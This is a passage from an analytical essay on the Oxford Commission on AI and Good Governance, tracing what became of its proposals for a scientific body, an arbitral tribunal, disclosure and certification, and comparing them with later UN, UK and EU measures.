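Suppose a welfare agency buys software from a foreign company to assess claims for housing benefit. The software wrongly classifies a cleaner's irregular wages as a steady income, and the agency refuses the claim. Both the agency and the company have opted in to the arbitral body.

The cleaner has not opted in. The commissioners wanted the body to resolve disputes involving the "subjects" of AI systems, but they described an opt-in only for public and private sector actors. She could agree to arbitration after the dispute arose, which would be fair if she remained free to go to court. If the agency put a consent clause on the application form, she could hardly refuse, because she needs the benefit. She might then lose her right to appeal to an ordinary court, depending on whether the rule on finality covered individuals as well as companies. If she never opted in, she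 could at most submit a note in a case between the agency and its supplier.

Even if she consents and wins, the New York Convention may not help her. It lets each country limit its obligations to disputes that its own law regards as commercial, and lets courts refuse enforcement when national law does not allow arbitrators to decide the subject. A claim to a state benefit is normally a matter of public law, so in many countries enforcement could fail on either ground. The agency might also have a simpler defence, because it promised to follow decisions only within national law, which may reserve benefit appeals for the country's own tribunals.

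It is also unclear what she would win, because the commissioners wrote of fast judgements and useful precedents but did not list the orders that the judges could make. She needs the agency to reassess her claim correctly and pay what it owes her, preferably before her rent is due. Other claimants with irregular wages need someone to correct the software. The Convention is most useful for collecting money from a losing party with assets abroad, which she does not need to do.

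The arbitral body would suit a dispute between the agency and the company much better. Both parties have consented, their contract is commercial, and compensation would be a sensible remedy if the software failed to meet its specification. The body could also hear disputes about intellectual property or the scope of a contract, two of the commissioners' own examples. Some of these disputes involve lock-in, so a quick and technically competent decision could help a small public body. But the people Neudert and Howard had worried about in 2020, who receive arbitrary decisions they cannot contest, would benefit only indirectly.

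The commissioners wrote that the parties would have to negotiate how the arbitral body would work, "perhaps as one of the starting concerns for the scientific body", and that its legal framework needed more research. They expected the framework to rest on private law, which governs dealings between people and companies. This would be a poor basis for a benefit claim, though a natural one for a supplier's contract. Rosen's decades in international commercial law may have influenced the choice of private law, but the report does not attribute the idea to any commissioner.

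A feasibility study was to come first, to estimate the costs of both bodies and consider where to put them, who should lead them and what staff and skills they would need. These are sensible questions, but they do not cover the cleaner's consent or remedy.

### A planned close with no successor

The feasibility study was the first of three immediate actions. The second was to consult national and multilateral agencies about how the new bodies could add to existing work. The third was to raise the proposals at international events over the following 36 months, in particular the UN's Summit of the Future, which the commissioners expected in September 2023. In its press release, *Political and civic action needed to ensure good governance* (2021), the Oxford Internet Institute described these as steps for policymakers and public servants. Neither the institute nor the commissioners named an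 organisation that had agreed to take any of the steps.

This was a serious weakness because the commission was about to end. Its end was expected, since the Portulans Institute had reported the eighteen-month term in August 2020. A term of that length starting at the launch on 28 July 2020 would end in late January 2022. The final report came out about six weeks before then, and the commissioners thanked their coordinator for her support "over the past 18 months". Nothing in this suggests that a funder withdrew or that the commissioners fell out.

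By their own count, the commissioners had funded and produced seven working papers and two opinion articles, hosted eight calls with experts, and held four round tables with their technical advisers. The seven papers include the two from 2020 but not the final report, which the commission numbered as the sixth in its 2021 series. The Oxford Internet Institute offered the final report in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese and Spanish.

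The commissioners also said that they had presented their work to senior policymakers and submitted evidence to national and multilateral agencies. They did not name the agencies or give dates, which makes it harder to check public records and trace the commission's influence.

A web search turned up no feasibility study or follow-up consultation, so there is no public sign that the first two actions went ahead. Someone may have done preparatory work without publishing it. The commission's website was still online in June 2026, with sections for reports, news and people.

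### The International Panel on the Information Environment

Some of the people involved in the commission later worked together at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation with its legal seat in Zurich. Howard co-founded it and was its chair when it launched publicly in May 2023. IPIE (2023) announced more than 200 affiliates at the launch, where Safiya Noble, another commissioner, took part in a discussion. Howard Rosen joined the board of trustees and became its vice-chair. His IPIE biography, *Howard Rosen*, mentions his membership of the commission and his continuing work with the Oxford Internet Institute. Julian King has also served on the board.

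The IPIE resembles the proposed scientific body in some ways. Its founders modelled it on the IPCC, and its first scientific panel studied standards for AI audits, which the commissioners had wanted their own body to research. *AI Audits Key to Governance* (2024), the panel's response to a UN advisory group, said that auditors had not agreed on what to audit, who should do it or when. Government auditors mostly checked legal compliance, businesses looked at their own risks, and civil-society groups weighed benefits and harms to society. The panel wanted audits to serve public accountability, with legal protection for academics and journalists who conduct them independently.

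The panel published a literature review in August 2024 and recommendations for a global auditing framework in February 2025. In the recommendations, IPIE (2025) observed that current audits rarely involve independent auditors or provide sufficient evidence. Neudert and Howard had suggested external audits in 2020, and a public body that wanted to follow that suggestion would find much more detail in the panel's publications than in the commission's own papers.

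But the idea for the IPIE was older than the final report, so the panel was not an outcome of it. According to PeaceTech Lab (2021), an American organisation that uses technology to prevent violence, its president Sheldon Himelfarb led a session at the Nobel Prize Summit in April 2021 to propose an "Intergovernmental Panel on the Information Environment". Howard spoke at the session and suggested that such a panel might be the place to start discussing what an algorithmic audit would look like. The commissioners published their plan for an IPCC-like body almost eight months later. If one proposal influenced the other, it is more likely that the IPIE proposal influenced the commission's.

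The body the commissioners wanted and the IPIE also differ in purpose. The commissioners wanted a body that would examine how governments buy and run AI, and they wrote of its "member states". The Sloan Foundation's *Balliol College in the University of Oxford* records a grant to Howard's college to form a panel on "algorithmic bias, manipulation, and misinformation". The IPIE stresses that it does not depend on national governments for money, and it has no arbitration arm. According to the menu on IPIE's *Board of Trustees*, its later panels have covered peacebuilding, child protection on social media, climate science and ways of measuring the information environment, and none of these is about public procurement.

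## What governments and international bodies did afterwards, 2022–2026

By late 2026, governments and the United Nations had measures in place that resembled most of the commission's recommendations. The main exception was the arbitral body. There is much less evidence that the commission influenced any of these measures.

### Traces of the commission's work

A web search for the commission's name and the titles of its papers found no citations in British guidance or audit reports, or in documents from the UN, the EU or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The search could have missed a footnote in a long annex.

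The search did find mentions in a forum for council practitioners, in the trade press and in academic papers. The forum comes closest to practical use, but a mention there does not show that any council changed how it bought AI systems. Policy Commons, an online library of policy documents, has a page on the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance. The page still describes what the commission "will investigate", so someone probably copied the text from the launch material. The listing makes the papers easier to find, but it isn't evidence that officials read them.

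Officials can use advice without citing it, and the commissioners did not name the agencies they had advised. The lack of citations is a reason to doubt the commission's influence, but it does not prove that the commission had none.

Personal and institutional links are not proof of influence either. In January 2025 the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, a group of British MPs and peers, held a session on AI in the public sector, recorded in its *AI & Government* (2025). One witness, Cosmina Dorobantu of the Alan Turing Institute, was also a fellow of the Oxford Internet Institute, which had convened the commission. But she was not a commissioner, and her fellowship does not show that she drew on the commission's papers.

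### The UN's scientific panel

The commission had suggested the UN's Summit of the Future as a "launch pad" for collaboration on AI. The summit took place in September 2024, a year later than the commissioners had expected, and governments adopted the Global Digital Compact there. According to the United Nations, the compact included a commitment to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN Secretary-General had proposed both the summit and the compact in September 2021, three months before the commission's final report.

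The UN General Assembly approved the panel's terms of reference without a vote in August 2025. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel analyses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It publishes one summary report a year, and thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. The reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and they do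 not cover military AI.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI is fairly close to the scientific body that the commissioners wanted. They had found the membership of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence too narrow, whereas the panel has two Chinese members and eight from African countries, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). None of the ten Oxford commissioners is a member of the panel.

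The panel's future is less secure than its design suggests. The UN General Assembly asked for secretariat support "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference during its 2027–28 session. The current members' terms run until February 2029.

The panel differs most from the commission's plan in its subject. Its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven fields, including AI science, the economy, security and human rights. Public administration is not one of them, and the panel discussed governments' own capacity only briefly. It concentrated on general-purpose systems, such as those behind chatbots, whereas the commission's working papers mostly dealt with narrower tools, such as the model that predicted which London houses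 needed inspecting.

Some of the United Nations panel's findings nevertheless help with questions the commission had left open. In 2020 Neudert and Howard had found little evidence on whether a human in the loop improves decisions. The panel concluded that adding a human reviewer "does not automatically improve outcomes", whether at the end of a process or at every step. It recommended assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, a lot of context or ethical judgement. A benefits office that followed this advice would send its caseworkers the unusual claims instead of asking them to approve every one.

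The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel also plans a series of briefs, which may cover topics such as AI in legal systems and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The second topic would be especially useful, because the panel counted more than 40 types of instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world results.

### Wendy Hall's role

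The strongest link between the commission and the UN panel is Wendy Hall, one of the ten commissioners. The UN appointed her to its High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 from more than 1,800 nominees, according to the University of Southampton's *UN appoint celebrated Southampton scientist Dame Wendy Hall to new AI body* (2023). Hall wrote in *A global voice on Artificial Intelligence* that she co-chaired the body's working group on governance with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* summarises a workshop she chaired in February 2024 on proposals for new international AI functions.

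The first recommendation in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the United Nations' advisory body, was to create a scientific panel. Minkara, on the website of the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of that recommendation. A former commissioner therefore helped lead the work that produced the panel.

It is much less clear that Hall took the idea from Oxford. She traced her work on AI policy to a review she carried out for the British government in 2017, and did not mention the commission. Canada and France had already proposed something similar in December 2018, when they announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the climate panel. This plan grew into the Global Partnership.

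The advisory body was also more cautious than the commissioners had been about taking the IPCC as a model. It listed the IPCC alongside scientific bodies on atomic radiation, biodiversity and Antarctica, and warned against copying any of them directly. Hall may well have drawn on her Oxford experience in these discussions, but no document found in the search shows that she did.

### No arbitral body

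No government or international organisation appears to have created anything like the proposed tribunal. The UN panel is not an equivalent, since UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

The UN's advisory body considered stronger institutions. During its consultations, some organisations asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth", and many people wanted remedies for harm. But the body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce. It also found that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Their reluctance is a serious obstacle to the commission's plan, which depended on governments helping to pay and waiving their immunity.

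The advisory body did not rule out an agency that might one day coordinate "remedies for harm", but the events it thought might justify one were extreme, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control. A cleaner losing her housing benefit because of a software error would fall far short of that threshold.

The cleaner would still have to rely on national institutions. The UN panel cited an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which found that human rights considerations effectively guided those decisions. These authorities can already help people in some disputes about automated systems, but they deal with the use of personal data, so she might need a tribunal or court to decide whether she was entitled to the money.

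The commissioners had also wanted the tribunal to alert the scientific body to problems that needed research. The UN panel will instead take account of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups that lasts up to two days. Delegates can raise general concerns but do not hear cases, so the panel will not regularly learn of problems from individual disputes.

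### Skills and guidance for officials

In June 2020, a month before the commission's launch, the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence published guidelines on buying AI, developed with the World Economic Forum. The guidelines advised officials to assess their data before starting a purchase, to focus on the problem rather than a particular product, and to avoid "black box" algorithms and lock-in. Ramizo and Vogl gave similar advice in 2021. If a later British document repeats this advice, the government's guidelines are the more likely source.

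The Government Digital Service published a broader guide, the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, in February 2025. Its ten principles include choosing the right tool for the job, involving commercial staff from the start and having the necessary skills. The commissioners had recommended a toolkit, and the Playbook is much closer to it than anything they produced themselves.

Chakraborty's *Beyond the Questionnaire* describes extensive checks on AI systems in Britain before deployment, based on the Playbook, departmental questionnaires and a transparency standard. The paper proposes a model for continuous checks, which were the aim of the commission's principle of persistent accountability. The proposal suggests that central government had not yet fully put that principle into practice.

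Departments need skilled staff to apply guidance on AI, and many were short of them. In a National Audit Office survey in 2023, 70% of the government bodies that responded said skills were a barrier to using AI. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data roles advertised in civil service campaigns in 2024 had gone unfilled. The committee also cited an estimate that 28% of central government's systems were outdated, which makes good data harder to obtain, and expressed concern about the dominance of a few large suppliers.

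Britain shares this problem with other countries. The United Nations panel wrote that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in technology and adapt their rules. In 2024, the UN's advisory body had already recommended a network of training centres, partly to teach public officials.

Lock-in also remained a concern five years after Ramizo's paper. *AI and the Public Sector* (2026), by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, proposes changing procurement practice to avoid lock-in and developing open-source alternatives to proprietary systems. It also proposes periodic audits and mandatory reporting of incidents.

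Models that an agency can download partly solve this problem. The UN panel pointed out that sensitive data can then stay on local computers and the producer cannot withdraw access. But the producer also cannot monitor misuse, and later changes to a model can weaken its safeguards. The agency would need skilled staff of its own to run and test the model, so this option is least practical for the public bodies most vulnerable to lock-in.

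### Public records of algorithms

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the nearest equivalent to the commission's proposal on disclosure. Public bodies use it to publish records of which algorithmic tools they use, how the tools work and why they chose them. The Cabinet Office released the first version on 29 November 2021, two weeks before the commission's final report, so the report cannot have inspired it.

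Vogl had suggested a public platform for councils' IT projects in April 2021, early enough to have had some effect. But the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had already recommended a mandatory transparency duty in November 2020, and the problem was well known by then. Much of what outsiders knew about the British government's use of AI came from freedom-of-information requests and procurement data that they struggled to understand.

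Few public bodies published records while the standard was voluntary. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for central departments, but the Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The requirement does not cover councils, so a researcher repeating Vogl's attempt to find out how many of them use AI would still face much the same difficulty.

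### Certification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules are due to apply in stages. Before a company sells a high-risk system, such as software that assesses eligibility for benefits, it must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses in public services, the company can do this itself. It must then register the system in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of it. Most of the database will be public, but entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section.

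This is less independent than the certification agency the commissioners proposed. The EU's database will help people find out which systems exist, but it is not the public record of failures the commissioners wanted.

Checking a system before it is sold also has limits. The United Nations panel argued that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its users and surroundings, not only the model. A company may be able to show that its benefits software works on test data, but it cannot know in advance how tired caseworkers in a particular office will use the results.

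The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the harmonised standards for these systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the standards were not ready. The duties would then apply to uses such as benefits decisions by December 2027 at the latest. In July 2026 the UN panel still wrote that companies "will have to" report serious incidents, which is one of those duties.

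McFadden and colleagues correctly predicted that the standards would take years, but the search found no sign that EU officials had acted on their paper. More broadly, the EU influenced the Oxford commission, which sponsored research on the EU's draft law after the European Commission published it in April 2021.

### Public education

None of these measures closely matches the commissioners' idea of advertising "benevolent" uses of AI. Governments promised in the Global Digital Compact to promote AI literacy, but the UN panel found that existing literacy frameworks were too narrow, poorly evaluated and not widely used. The UN's advisory body suggested public awareness campaigns, though these would warn people that AI can undermine reliable information.

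### Why resemblance is weak evidence

A commission report could not have influenced a decision made before it was published, such as the first version of the British transparency standard. The commission could still have affected a later revision, but to show this, someone would need to identify the change and connect it to the commission's work.

Later guidance may also resemble the commission's reports because both drew on a common source. In May 2019 the OECD's members adopted principles on AI that included fairness, transparency and accountability, and the G20 group of large economies adopted similar ones the following month. The commissioners and the officials who wrote the later guidance probably knew these principles, so the two groups could have reached similar conclusions without any contact.

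A call for transparency in a government guide on AI is weak evidence that the commission influenced it. If 90% of new guides would include such a call without the commission's help, and every guide it influenced would include one, then finding one multiplies the odds of influence by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. An unusual proposal would be much stronger evidence. For example, a government would be unlikely to set up an AI tribunal with opt-in clauses and a waiver of immunity by coincidence. But nobody appears to have adopted the tribunal, which was the commission's most distinctive idea.

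| Recommendation | Nearest measure | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific body | UN scientific panel on AI, appointed in 2026 | Shared people only: Hall served on the advisory body that recommended it |
| Arbitral body | None | None found |
| Trained officials and toolkits | UK AI Playbook, 2025 | None found; similar British guidelines date from June 2020 |
| Disclosure | UK transparency standard, mandatory for central departments since 2024 | None found; the first version came before the final report |
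| Certification | Conformity assessment and database under the EU AI Act | None found; the draft law came before the final report |
| Public education | AI literacy commitment in the Global Digital Compact, 2024 | None found |
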